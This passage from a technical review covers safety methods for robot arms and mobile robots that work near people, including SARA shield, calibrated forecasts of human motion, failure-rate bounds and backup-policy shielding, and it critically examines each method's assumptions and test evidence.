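In a hypothetical case, the hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and brakes in 0.3 seconds. The measured positions are exact, so C is zero. The hand covers 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the robot stops. The robot covers 0.05 metres before braking and 0.075 metres while braking. The required distance is about 0.77 metres, and the hand accounts for more than 80 per cent of it.

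If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes at the same rate, the distance falls to about 0.44 metres. Most of the reduction comes from the shorter braking time, which gives the hand less time to approach.

The shield uses the actual braking time, path and position of every link instead of imposing one such distance on the whole workspace, so a slow link can work closer to the person than a fast one. Thumm and colleagues report that methods of this type let a robot keep operating with a person about 0.2 metres away, provided that sensors measure the person's pose continuously. They calculated that with a fixed zone, their own robot would have to stop whenever any body part came within 1.17 metres of its base.

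### Reinforcement learning with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff tested the 2022 version in simulation on a six-joint arm mounted on a table. A recorded human figure walked up to the table and worked there with a wrench. The policy received the arm's joint positions and speeds, the goal, and the positions of the person's wrists and head. A training episode ended when the arm reached its goal, collided, or had taken 100 actions.

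In the first experiment, which used random goals, the arm caused a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both policies ended training with a success rate of about 65 per cent, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster. About 10 per cent of the shielded episodes ended because the person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as a safe collision. The other 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal.

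In the second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25 per cent of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy had no dangerous collisions and learned to go around the person. The shield appears to have helped learning here because a collision ends the episode, so a policy that keeps colliding collects little experience of what lies beyond the person.

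The simulation tested a narrow range of behaviour. All episodes used one motion recording, with its starting position shifted by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and its starting time by up to a second. The recorded person could not react to the arm, and the simulation gave the shield exact positions. The absence of dangerous collisions is therefore good evidence that the software implements the proof correctly, but weak evidence that the proof's assumptions hold around real people.

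### Permitting contact

A shield that forbids all contact makes a handover impossible and stops the arm whenever someone works close by. The version by Thumm and colleagues therefore accepts a plan if one of three conditions holds for each robot link, body part and time interval:

- The link and the body part cannot touch.
- They can touch, but the link cannot trap the body part, and its kinetic energy is below the limit for unconstrained contact.
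- The link might trap the body part, and its kinetic energy is below the limit for constrained contact.

The shield rejects the whole plan if a single check fails. Suppose the gripper is moving down towards the table beside the person's hand. Early in the movement, it could only push the hand away, and its energy is below the limit for free contact. Near the table, it could trap the hand, and its energy is still above the lower limit for trapped contact. The shield rejects the plan even if the arm would slow down enough a moment later.

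The shield first treats trapping as possible whenever a body part's reachable set touches a fixed object, such as a table or wall, or the body part could touch two robot links at once. Near a table, the first condition would almost always hold, so the shield uses three further tests to rule out trapping.

One test checks whether the gap between a robot link and the table stays wider than a hand, in which case the link cannot pin the hand against the table. The shield uses the 95th-percentile hand width from a German standard of body measurements, so the operator has to tell the system if an unusually large person will be working there.

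Another test concerns the direction of movement. A link that is moving away from the table cannot trap anything against it, but every point on the link has to be moving away. When a link rotates, its near end may rise while its far end comes down. For a capsule of length l and radius r, the shield calculates a lower bound on how fast any of its points moves away from a surface:

v_min = n · v₁ − (l + r) · |n × ω|

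Here n points straight out from the surface, v₁ is the velocity of one end of the link, and ω is the link's rotation. For example, a link might be 40 centimetres long with a radius of 5 centimetres, and its near end might be rising from the table at 0.3 metres per second. If the link rotates at 0.5 radians per second about an axis parallel to the table, the bound is about 0.08 metres per second, so no point is descending and trapping is impossible. At 1 radian per second, the bound is −0.15 metres per second, and the shield must treat the link as able to trap a hand. The full calculation also includes measurement errors and changes of speed within the interval.

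In the remaining test, the shield skips pairs of links whose shape or joint limits prevent them from closing on a body part. Many arms have such pairs.

The gap test could give the wrong result when one hand lies on top of another, because together they are thicker than either one. The shield therefore treats body parts that could be touching as one part, adding up their diameters and applying the lowest of their energy limits.

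### The energy limits

The shield calculates the kinetic energy behind a contact with link i from the speeds of the joints between the base and that link:

T_i = ½ q̇ᵢᵀ B q̇ᵢ

where B is the arm's inertia matrix and q̇ᵢ is the list of joint speeds, with zeros for all joints beyond link i. If the robot's upper arm touches a person, for example, the turning of its wrist does not count. Unlike the safe motion unit, the formula needs no contact direction.

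The inner links of most collaborative arms are blunt, so the separate limits for sharp shapes matter mainly for the gripper or tool. The limits for parts of the body other than the hand include:

| Body part | Blunt, trapped or free (J) | Edge, trapped (J) | Edge, free (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

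These limits allow a sharp-edged tool with an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms to move towards a forearm at about 0.42 metres per second if the forearm can move away, but at only 0.10 metres per second if the tool could trap it.

The limits for sharp shapes come from animal tests that used perpendicular blows, but a tool often strikes at an angle. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 angled collisions with pig feet that could swing away. Angled blows caused fewer injuries than perpendicular ones, so the perpendicular limits appear cautious for free contact. The tests also produced 50 skin abrasions, a type of injury not reported in the earlier experiments. They did not cover trapped tissue, for which the limits are lowest.

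### How much faster the robot can work

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary arm, such as building a tower of blocks or driving screws. They then simulated how the arm would have moved around these people under different safety methods while it travelled between two points on the table. Efficiency is the share of its movement that the arm completed in the same time as an arm without any safety method. The results for a blunt tool, averaged over 30 trials of three minutes each, were:

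| Method | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone enters a fixed zone | 6.8 |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 |
| Reachable sets, no contact permitted | 59.2 |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone enters a fixed zone | 64.5 |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3 |
| Speed limit from the reflected mass (safe motion unit) | 83.4 |
| SARA shield | 92.6 |

With sharp tools, the full shield reached 92.5 per cent. Each check took 0.41 milliseconds on average, fast enough for the real arm's 6-millisecond control cycle. In trials with that arm, a Schunk LWA 4P, the shield achieved 93.7 per cent and the version without contact achieved 55.9 per cent. The agreement with the simulation matters because the people in the recordings were beside a motionless robot, whereas the people in the trials could see it move.

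Two details weaken the comparison. First, the safe motion unit does not classify contacts, so it had to use the limits for trapped contact throughout, and part of its disadvantage comes from those limits. Second, classification raised efficiency with a blunt tool from 82.3 to 92.6 per cent, but the blunt limits are the same for trapped and free contact, so higher limits for single body parts cannot explain this gain. It may come from the rule for combined body parts, which applies the lowest limit of the group only if trapping is possible.

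Factory robots with learned controllers still use fixed zones. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that soldered cables on a production line run by its maker, Neuromeka. It worked without a fence for more than five hours and completed 108 motors. A neural network used laser measurements to detect obstacles around the robot, which slowed down when something entered an outer zone and stopped when something entered an inner one. Workers approached only every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload parts, so stopping interrupted little work. Fixed zones interrupt work far more at a shared table, where someone is within reach most of the time.

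### The collision tests

Thumm and colleagues used a force gauge to test trapped contact and a pendulum to test free contact. The gauge imitated the stiffness of five body parts, and the arm struck it five times for each combination of body part and tool shape, 100 times in all. No initial impact exceeded its force limit. For sharp tools, they calculated the limit from the permitted energy, using the spring model in the standard. For an edge against a trapped hand, 0.02 joules corresponds to about 55 newtons. They entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test shows that the arm slows down enough when the shield has the person's correct position, but not whether the sensors would detect the person.

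In the pendulum test, the researchers set the shield's energy limit to 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.55 or 0.7 joules and let the arm strike pendulums weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms. They repeated each combination five times and left out the heaviest pendulum at the highest limit to protect the robot. A motion-tracking system measured how high the pendulum swung, from which they calculated the energy it had gained:

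E = m g Δz

A pendulum of 1.1 kilograms that gains 0.1 joules rises by 9 millimetres. All measured energies were below the chosen limit, and far below it at higher speeds.

The pendulum test supports the claim that little energy reached the pendulum, but it does not establish that the arm's own energy stayed below the limit. Thumm and colleagues argue from conservation of energy that the robot's energy at contact cannot have exceeded the pendulum's. Conservation of energy gives the opposite bound, because the pendulum cannot gain more energy than the robot had. How much it gains depends on the masses and the rebound. The arm had a reflected mass of 4.3 kilograms at the point of contact. In a perfectly elastic collision with a pendulum of similar mass, it would pass on almost all its energy. If the two moved on together without rebounding, the pendulum would receive only about a quarter, so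 a reading of 0.2 joules could come from an arm carrying 0.8. The researchers suggest that the low readings at higher speeds may mean the contact was not elastic. The arm's own energy matters for sharp tools because the injury tests relate damage to the energy of the striking object.

### Fewer emergency stops

A shield that brakes often is safe but unpleasant to work with, and each stop delays the task. One remedy is to reduce the policy's reward each time the shield intervenes, but Thumm, Pelat and Althoff found the penalty hard to tune. In one simulated driving task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 produced a policy that avoided triggering the shield no matter how much its task performance suffered.

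One proposal is to change risky actions before the robot starts them. The normal shield verifies only the next small step and a stop, while the additional check covers the entire action and a stop. If the robot could collide with the person during this longer plan, the system looks for a different action. With early replacement, it draws random actions until one passes, and if none does, the robot executes a neutral action such as staying where it is. With early projection, it keeps the direction of the original action and shortens the movement to the longest stretch that is free of possible collisions. The normal shield keeps running, so a poor choice of new action cannot make the robot unsafe.

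A simulated arm learned to reach a target near a moving person. With the shield alone, it needed an emergency manoeuvre in up to 7.5 per cent of its actions at the start of training and 2.5 per cent by the end. Replacement and projection each reduced the rate after training to about 0.25 per cent, or from ten interventions to one in an episode of 400 actions. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. Projection also worked well in the driving tasks of Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated environments. Replacement was less effective there because random draws often failed to produce an action that passed the shield's check.

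These figures count only the emergency manoeuvres. They leave out the actions that the system replaced or shortened beforehand, although those changes are also interventions. The results show smoother movement, but not that the policy itself proposes fewer risky actions.

### Human-Robot Gym

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) presents a public simulation in which researchers can train policies under the shield. It includes seven robot arms and eight tasks, such as lifting a board together, hammering and handing over objects. Recordings of real people, between 8 and 15 per task, animate the human figure. If the person has to wait for the robot, the software plays part of the recording back and forth at varying speed so that the figure doesn't freeze.

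The shield has two modes. Six tasks use the mode that stops the arm before contact. The two handover tasks use an early contact mode, which slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before it could touch the person. That is a fiftieth of the industrial reduced speed, and the energy limits of the later shield would allow much higher speeds. The simulation also classifies contact with the person as safe or critical.

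The published comparison measures success rate and reward on six tasks. The policies mastered reaching and picking up objects, did moderately well at collaborative lifting and handing objects to the person, and failed at taking objects from the person and collaborative block stacking. To test whether the policies merely memorise the recordings, the researchers trained on seven recordings of the lifting task and tested on the other two. Performance on the unseen recordings was only slightly lower.

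Human-Robot Gym measures how useful a policy can be while a shield checks its actions, so a high score is not evidence that the shield works. Apart from waiting for certain events, the human figure follows a recording whatever the robot does, so it cannot flinch or try to push the arm away.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof covers only people, robots and rooms that behave as the model assumes. The 2022 version assumes the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. The later version allows for tracking errors and for errors and delays in measuring the person, but someone has to supply an upper bound for each. If the real delay is 50 milliseconds longer than the bound, the human capsules are 8 centimetres too small at 1.6 metres per second. An arm carrying a heavier object than its model includes may take longer to stop than the shield calculated. The researchers located the person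 with a motion-tracking system in the laboratory. Errors in estimates from ordinary cameras are harder to bound.

The 2022 paper assumes that people move at up to 2 metres per second and the later one assumes 1.6, although both cite the same standard, ISO 13855. Using 2 metres per second raises the distance in the worked example from 0.77 to 0.93 metres. People can move faster than either speed. If someone stumbles and throws out a hand at 3 metres per second, the hand travels 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds, but the example allows for only 0.64 metres in that time. Most of the time, though, the assumed speed is far too high, because people seldom lunge at a robot. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, call the worst-case model highly conservative and replace it with predictions that have a statistical error margin.

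The contact version treats the person's speed inconsistently. Its check for possible contact assumes a hand can approach at 1.6 metres per second, but its energy check counts only the robot's speed, on the assumption that the person does not move into a harmful contact. Under the blunt limit for the hand, an arm with a reflected mass of 4.3 kilograms may move at 0.48 metres per second. According to the spring model, it would strike a stationary free hand with about 95 newtons. If the hand came towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the force would be about 410 newtons, well above the 280 that the standard permits. The assumption is hard to avoid for any shield that permits contact, because a fast hand can exceed the limit even against a stationary arm. However, it excludes the startled or careless movements that are likely to cause accidents.

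To recognise trapping, the shield also needs a model of every fixed object the robot could pin someone against. A factory can measure its tables and walls once, but in a kitchen someone may push a chair behind the person or leave a heavy pot on the counter. If the model lacks such an object, the shield may classify a trapped hand as free, and for a tool with an edge it would then permit almost 19 times the energy it should.

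The shield limits the first impact, but a separate mechanism must handle sustained pressure. The shield's fallback is a full stop, and a stopped arm can keep pressing on a trapped hand until something makes it retreat. In their experiments, Thumm and colleagues triggered the response to contact with a force sensor on the end of the arm, where the test collisions took place. That sensor would not detect a hand caught further up, at the robot's elbow.

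## Allowing for error in where the person is and will be

SARA shield is cautious because it assumes worst-case human movement. In their 2026 work on camera-based collaboration, Thumm and colleagues replace that assumption with a neural network's forecast of the person's next movements. The forecast can be wrong by any amount, so they surround each joint's predicted position with a margin based on the network's past errors. The shield then checks the robot's plan against these regions, which are smaller than the worst-case ones.

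### From camera images to a forecast

The system takes 25 pairs of images a second from two cameras. In each image, a neural network locates 13 joints of the body and estimates how uncertain each position is. The software then calculates each joint's position in space by finding where the two cameras' lines of sight to it cross, and uses the uncertainties from the images to calculate how uncertain that position is.

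A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to predict the next ten (0.4 seconds). For each joint and time step, it outputs a predicted position and a covariance matrix, which describes how far and in which directions the true position is likely to deviate from the prediction.

Given exact past poses, the forecast is off by an average of 2.2 centimetres after 80 milliseconds and 6.9 centimetres after 400 milliseconds. Assuming that the person stays still gives average errors of 2.4 and 8.8 centimetres, so the forecast is only modestly better. Rare large errors matter more for safety than the average error.

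### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction is a way to size an error margin from held-out data so that it covers a new case with a chosen probability, 1 − ε. For one joint at one time step, the procedure is:

1. Set aside n recorded movements that the network did not see in training.
2. Score each forecast by its error in units of its own stated uncertainty: A = ‖p − p̂‖ / σ. Here p is the true position, p̂ the predicted one, and σ the standard deviation in the direction in which the network is least certain.
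3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it a.
4. Around each new prediction, draw a sphere of radius a · σ.

With 99 recorded cases and ε = 0.1, the rule picks the 90th smallest score. If that score is 3, a wrist with a σ of 4 centimetres gets a margin of 12 centimetres, and a shoulder with a σ of 1 centimetre gets a margin of 3 centimetres.

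The rule works if the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probabilities. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so with 100 places it has a 90 per cent chance of falling at or below the 90th. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, and whatever distribution its errors follow. The same ranking can set the threshold for a learned safety value, as *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows for a robot that must not spill a bottle.

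High coverage requires a lot of data. Thumm and colleagues chose 99.99 per cent, so ε is 0.0001. With 5,000 cases, the rule sets the margin at the 5,001st smallest score, which does not exist, so only an infinite margin would guarantee that coverage. The smallest n that works is 9,999, and the margin is then the largest score in the set. Ten thousand overlapping clips from one recording contain much less information than ten thousand separate movements.

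The guarantee applies to each sphere separately, and a forecast has 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at each of ten time steps. If each sphere misses once in 10,000 cases, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 1.3 per cent. Thumm and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which gives each forecast the largest of its 130 spheres' scores and uses a single multiplier a for all the spheres. This version covers the whole forecast with 99.99 per cent probability.

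To use the spheres in the shield, the software connects neighbouring joints with capsules and adds the thickness of the body part. For moments between forecast steps, it enlarges the spheres at 2 metres per second.

### Coverage on recorded movements

Thumm and colleagues tested the method on Human3.6M, a standard dataset of recorded human motion. They trained the networks on five people, calibrated the margins on half the recordings of a sixth, and tested on a seventh. About 1.6 in 10,000 joint positions fell outside their spheres, compared with a target of 1 in 10,000. One possible reason is that the sixth and seventh people move differently, so the test cases were not fully exchangeable with the calibration cases.

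The median volume of the spheres was 0.090 cubic metres. The constant-speed model of ISO 13855, set to 2 metres per second, gave a median of 0.686 cubic metres, 7.6 times as much. These volumes correspond to radii of about 28 and 55 centimetres, so the spheres roughly halve the margin around a joint.

### Estimating dangerous failures per hour

A joint outside its sphere does not cause an accident unless the robot happens to be there. Thumm and colleagues therefore split PFH_D into three factors:

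PFH_D = N · P(F) · P(D | F)

N is the number of safety checks per hour, which is 900,000 at one check every 4 milliseconds. F is the event that at least one joint leaves its sphere. D is the event that the robot touches the person even though the plan passed the shield's check.

They estimated P(F) from the recorded movements, where 436 forecasts failed. Consecutive forecasts share 49 of their 50 input poses, so they treated the test data as far fewer independent cases. This gave an upper limit on P(F) of 1.3 per cent.

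To estimate P(D | F), they replayed the failed forecasts around a simulated robot arm, each time placing the person at a random position and angle and starting at a random moment of a recorded pick-and-place movement. The arm touched the person four times in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements. Allowing for chance, that puts P(D | F) below about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying the three factors gives an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999 per cent confidence. That is just under the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d. A fifth contact would have put the bound over the limit, at about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶.

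| Method | Joint positions outside the set | Median volume (m³) | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed of 2 m/s | 5 in a million | 0.686 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one multiplier per joint and time step | 160 in a million | 0.090 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, a single multiplier | 1 in a million | 0.413 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gaussian margins | 6,800 in a million | 0.011 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

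The Gaussian margins assume that the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a radius of about 4.6 standard deviations would cover 99.99 per cent of them. Large errors were far more common than this distribution predicts, and the bound with these margins corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 62 hours. Calibrating the margins on held-out errors roughly doubled the typical radius and brought the bound below the target.

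The bound depends heavily on where the simulation puts the person. The simulated person is always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone who shares a table with the arm might be in its path almost all the time, about 26 times as long. If the risk grows in proportion, the bound rises to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 25 times the limit. The single-multiplier version would still meet the limit, at about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but its median volume is more than four times as large.

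The test also depends on one person's recorded movements, which don't respond to the arm's position. Thumm and colleagues removed every movement faster than 2 metres per second, so the result does not cover a sudden lunge. They describe their bound as necessary but not sufficient for level d, because ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the design of the control system. Their system has a single channel and no redundant hardware to take over if a camera or computer fails.

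They also ran the system on a real Franka arm with a depth camera. In every trial, the arm stopped before the operator could reach it, but they do not say how many trials they ran.

### The rule of three

The strength of the evidence from a test with no failures depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. For large n, this rate is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

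A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, engineers would have to run it for three million hours without one. Running continuously, a single robot would take 342 years to do this, and a thousand robots would take about four months. If one failure occurred, the engineers would need about 4.7 million hours in total. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever developers retrain the policy, because the new policy may behave differently.

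Hardware tests alone can't practically establish such low rates, so Thumm and colleagues multiply a rate measured on recordings by one measured in simulation. A computer can simulate billions of placements, but running more of them doesn't correct a wrong assumption about where people stand or how they move. Hardware trials are still needed to find errors that the simulation leaves out, such as a badly mounted camera.

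### Calibrating the safety condition

An error in the person's predicted position doesn't always matter. If the robot is passing on the left, a person who steps further right than predicted is in no danger. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta et al., 2026) therefore calibrates the error in the safety condition itself.

In their tests, the control barrier function h is the squared distance between robot and person minus one square metre. The barrier condition requires b = dh/dt + κh to be at least zero, where κ is a positive constant. They also subtract a small allowance for the time between control steps. The robot cannot compute b exactly because b depends on what the person does next, so it predicts a value b̂ and requires b̂ to be at least a safety margin λ. An action with b̂ = 0.5 passes if λ is 0.3 and fails if λ is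 0.6.

Conformal risk control sets λ by limiting an average loss, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits the share of misses. The loss here is the amount by which the error |b − b̂| exceeds λ. With a margin of 0.3, an error of 0.5 counts as 0.2 and an error of 0.2 counts as zero. In its basic form, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses in the calibration data, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the permitted average.

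A low average loss can still include a few large errors. To convert the average loss into a probability, Gonzales and colleagues add a further margin of α/γ, where γ is the accepted chance of failure. They set α to 0.01 in their experiments. For a 99 per cent guarantee, γ is also 0.01, so the extra margin is 1. That is large compared with κh, which is only 1.25 at a distance of 1.5 metres. Their published algorithm for use on the robot subtracts λ but not this extra margin.

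A small neural network adjusts λ to the situation, for example to the distance between robot and person. In 500 simulated runs through a crowd, the robot collided in 3.0 per cent and reached its goal in 84.8 per cent with the adjustable margin. With a fixed margin, it collided in 10.2 per cent and reached its goal in 31.6 per cent. With no margin, it collided in 38.8 per cent and reached its goal in 96.4 per cent. These collision rates are far too high for a real robot near people. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the system misses its 99 per cent target because the network estimates the margin imperfectly.

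### Recalibrating while the robot moves

A margin computed in advance can become too small when a crowd gets denser or people start to hurry. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a navigation system that keeps adjusting its margins. The system forecasts pedestrians' paths over 12 time steps and keeps a separate threshold for each step. Once the pedestrians have moved, it compares the forecast with their actual positions. It raises the threshold after a miss and lowers it slightly after a hit. If the target is one miss in 20, a miss raises the threshold 19 times as much as a hit lowers it, so the increases and decreases balance at about that rate. A further term raises the threshold sharply if misses keep accumulating.

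Large margins can leave a planner with no permitted path. CoCoNav's planner therefore treats the margins as costs, so it can always produce a path. A separate check then accepts the path only if it keeps the full clearance at every step. If the path fails, the system checks prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and the system records that it had no certified action.

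The guarantee concerns the long run. The share of time steps with too little clearance is at most

δ + r + m

where δ is the target miss rate, m is the share of steps in which the system lost track of a pedestrian or had no certified action (steps with both count twice), and r is an allowance that shrinks with time. It shrinks slowly. If the constant that scales it is 1, and the system updates ten times a second, r is still about 0.15 after an hour. The violations could also all fall in one crowded minute, so the bound gives little protection to the person beside the robot at that moment.

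In simulation, Guo and colleagues tested three crowd patterns with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians and ran ten trials of each combination. The robot collided in 2 of the 90 trials and reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of the trials for each combination. With 12 pedestrians crossing its path, a sampling-based planner called MPPI collided in all ten trials, while CoCoNav collided in one. Another planner with adaptive conformal margins seldom collided but was so cautious that it often ran out of time.

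Ten trials are too few to compare low collision rates. By the calculation behind the rule of three, ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent. Guo and colleagues report a collision rate of 10 per cent in one experiment and 20 per cent in another for the same crowd pattern with eight pedestrians. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot. The system's margins cover errors in the forecast but not in the measured positions of the pedestrians.

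### Certifying candidate actions before a critic ranks them

A calibrated forecast can also help a robot choose among several candidate actions. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) uses diffusion policies, which generate short sequences of commands from random noise and so can propose many different actions in the same situation. Its controller, CAST, draws eight candidates and checks each against the forecast and its margin. A critic, a group of networks trained to predict task success, then picks the best of those that passed.

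When actions are certified before the critic chooses among them, a mistake by the critic can make the robot fail its task but cannot make a certified action unsafe. The usual alternative is to correct the critic's choice afterwards, which may produce an action the critic never scored. In a simulated task of moving a can past an obstacle, both orders succeeded without touching the obstacle in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 61 per cent for a filter without a critic. The order mattered when the correction had to be large. Under a tight limit on the arm's effort, certifying first succeeded in 53 per cent of trials and choosing first in 16 per cent.

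Moroncelli and Roveda calibrate over whole episodes. Each episode's score is its largest forecast error, scaled for the time step, so the margin covers every moment of a new episode with probability 1 − ε. Their rule requires at least 1/ε recorded episodes, or 20 for 95 per cent coverage and 10,000 for 99.99 per cent.

They tested this calibration with a simulated wheeled robot and a crossing pedestrian, using 95 per cent coverage. If no candidate action passed the check, the robot either executed a corrected action that might also fail it, or followed the braking manoeuvre verified with its last certified action. Braking raised CAST's success rate from 60 to 81 per cent, but contacts also rose, from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent of episodes. With braking, every contact happened after the robot had stopped. Such a contact may do little harm if the robot is wheeled, but a stopped arm holding a knife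 could still injure someone.

An action that passes can still lead to a dead end, where the policy no longer proposes anything safe. A variant called CAST-V simulates what the policy might do next and avoids such actions. With the braking rule, it succeeded in 93 per cent of episodes and had no contact in 1,500 episodes. By the rule of three, the true contact rate could still be as high as one episode in 500.

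### When people react to the robot

All of these margins depend on recordings of how people behaved, and people behave differently when the robot moves differently. Suppose engineers calibrate the margins while an arm keeps half a metre from the person's hand. The errors are small, so the shield now lets the arm work 30 centimetres away. The person starts to hesitate or snatch their hand back, which never happened in the recordings. New recordings would change the margins, which would change the robot's behaviour and, in turn, the person's reactions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this circular dependence and concludes that it violates exchangeability.

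The constant-speed model does not have this problem, because it covers every reaction slower than its assumed speed. Thumm and colleagues give up that protection in return for smaller regions, and they claim their failure rate only for the distribution they tested. To catch unfamiliar inputs, they add one detector for images and another for sequences of poses. When the image detector raises an alarm, the system substitutes a pose from an earlier forecast. This cut the interruptions caused by missing valid poses by 24 per cent, but the calibration doesn't cover forecasts reused in this way. The detectors also missed almost all the dangerous cases in the recorded data, removing only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts. A person can flinch after two seconds of ordinary movement, in which a detector would find nothing unusual.

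Gonzales and colleagues weight some calibration data more heavily than the rest and add a term for the remaining mismatch. They cannot easily calculate that term but expect it to be small if behaviour changes gradually, whereas a startled person changes behaviour abruptly. Their model of human motion also comes from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so it can only predict that people will react to a robot as they would to another pedestrian. They acknowledge that the method works less well when behaviour in use differs from the calibration data.

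CoCoNav addresses the problem most directly, since its long-run bound does not require exchangeability and its margins grow when people become harder to predict. But the margins grow only after the forecasts have failed, and one failure near a person may be enough to cause an injury. Moroncelli and Roveda rule out the problem by assuming that the moving hazard ignores the robot, which is reasonable for a conveyor belt but not for a person at the same table.

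Other researchers try to calibrate for people's reactions to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* bounds how far people's behaviour can shift when the robot's policy changes, allows for that shift in the safety margin, and gives conditions under which repeated updates converge. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternates between adjusting the controller and recalibrating. In simulations with two and three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6 per cent over other conformal methods. Measuring how strongly real people respond to a change in a robot's behaviour would require new experiments with volunteers.

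*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) presents a filter that relies on inferences about other agents. It also acknowledges that interaction may invalidate the filter's guarantees. When those inferences are unreliable, the paper suggests switching to a more conservative filter that does not use them. On a robot arm, the constant-speed version of SARA shield could serve as that filter, provided the switch happens while the arm still has room to stop.

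## Simulated rollouts and trained risk networks as collision predictors

Calibrated forecasts predict where the person will be, and a geometric check then shows whether the robot could get in the way. A physics simulator or a neural network can instead predict the collision itself. The simulator runs the robot and the person forward and records whether they touch, while the network learns from many such runs how often they do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on the same scenes with the same fallback. Newer risk predictors exist, but few studies allow such a direct comparison. Kiemel's doctoral dissertation, *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives further details of the same experiments.

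### A fallback trained only to evade

The fallback in this study is a second policy, the backup policy, whose only task is to avoid collisions. Kiemel and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning before they trained any task policy. It earned more reward the farther the arm stayed from moving obstacles, fixed objects and itself, up to a set distance, and a bonus for finishing an episode without a collision. The rewards were never negative, because a policy that is penalized at every step may do best by crashing early.

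Each training episode lasted up to 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. It began with the arm in a random posture and already moving, since the backup policy may have to take over at any moment. After training, 94 per cent of episodes beside a simulated person ended without a collision, compared with 51 per cent before. The figure cannot reach 100 per cent because some random starts make a collision unavoidable. From starting states in which the first two seconds were safe, the trained policy ran for more than 40,000 seconds (about 11 hours) on average before a collision. It could usually move the arm to a part of the workspace the person did not reach.

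### One proposed step, then N evasive steps

The task policy proposes an action ten times a second. Before the arm moves, the simulator runs that action for one step and then the backup policy for N more steps. If nothing collides in the simulation, the arm carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the backup policy's action.

The rule resembles the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), where a learned policy may act only if a backup policy could still recover the robot afterwards. Bastani assumed known and fully predictable dynamics, and his backup policy brings the robot to a stop. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the rule to dynamics with a random component.

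The backup action should be safe because the previous successful check already included it. SARA shield relies on a similar argument but accounts for every movement the person could make, whereas the background simulation plays out only one. The simulation also covers only N evasive steps and need not end in a state where the arm can stay safely. If the arm has to evade for more than N steps in a row, the simulator has not checked the later steps.

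When only the robot moves, both gaps close, because a stopped arm on a stable base cannot hit anything. Kiemel tested this case in simulation on ARMAR-6, a humanoid on a stable base, with braking as the fallback. Under a policy trained without the check, the robot hit its own body or the floor in 64.8 per cent of eight-second episodes. With the check in place, it had no collisions in 900 episodes.

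A check of this kind can also block harmless actions, because it evaluates the backup manoeuvre rather than the task policy's next actions. Suppose the arm is passing between the person's hand and a shelf. Continuing might be safe, while turning back halfway would hit the hand. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* describes gatekeeper, a method that avoids some of these interventions. It tests switching to the backup at several later moments and accepts the action if any of those switches works.

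### Random actions beside a simulated person

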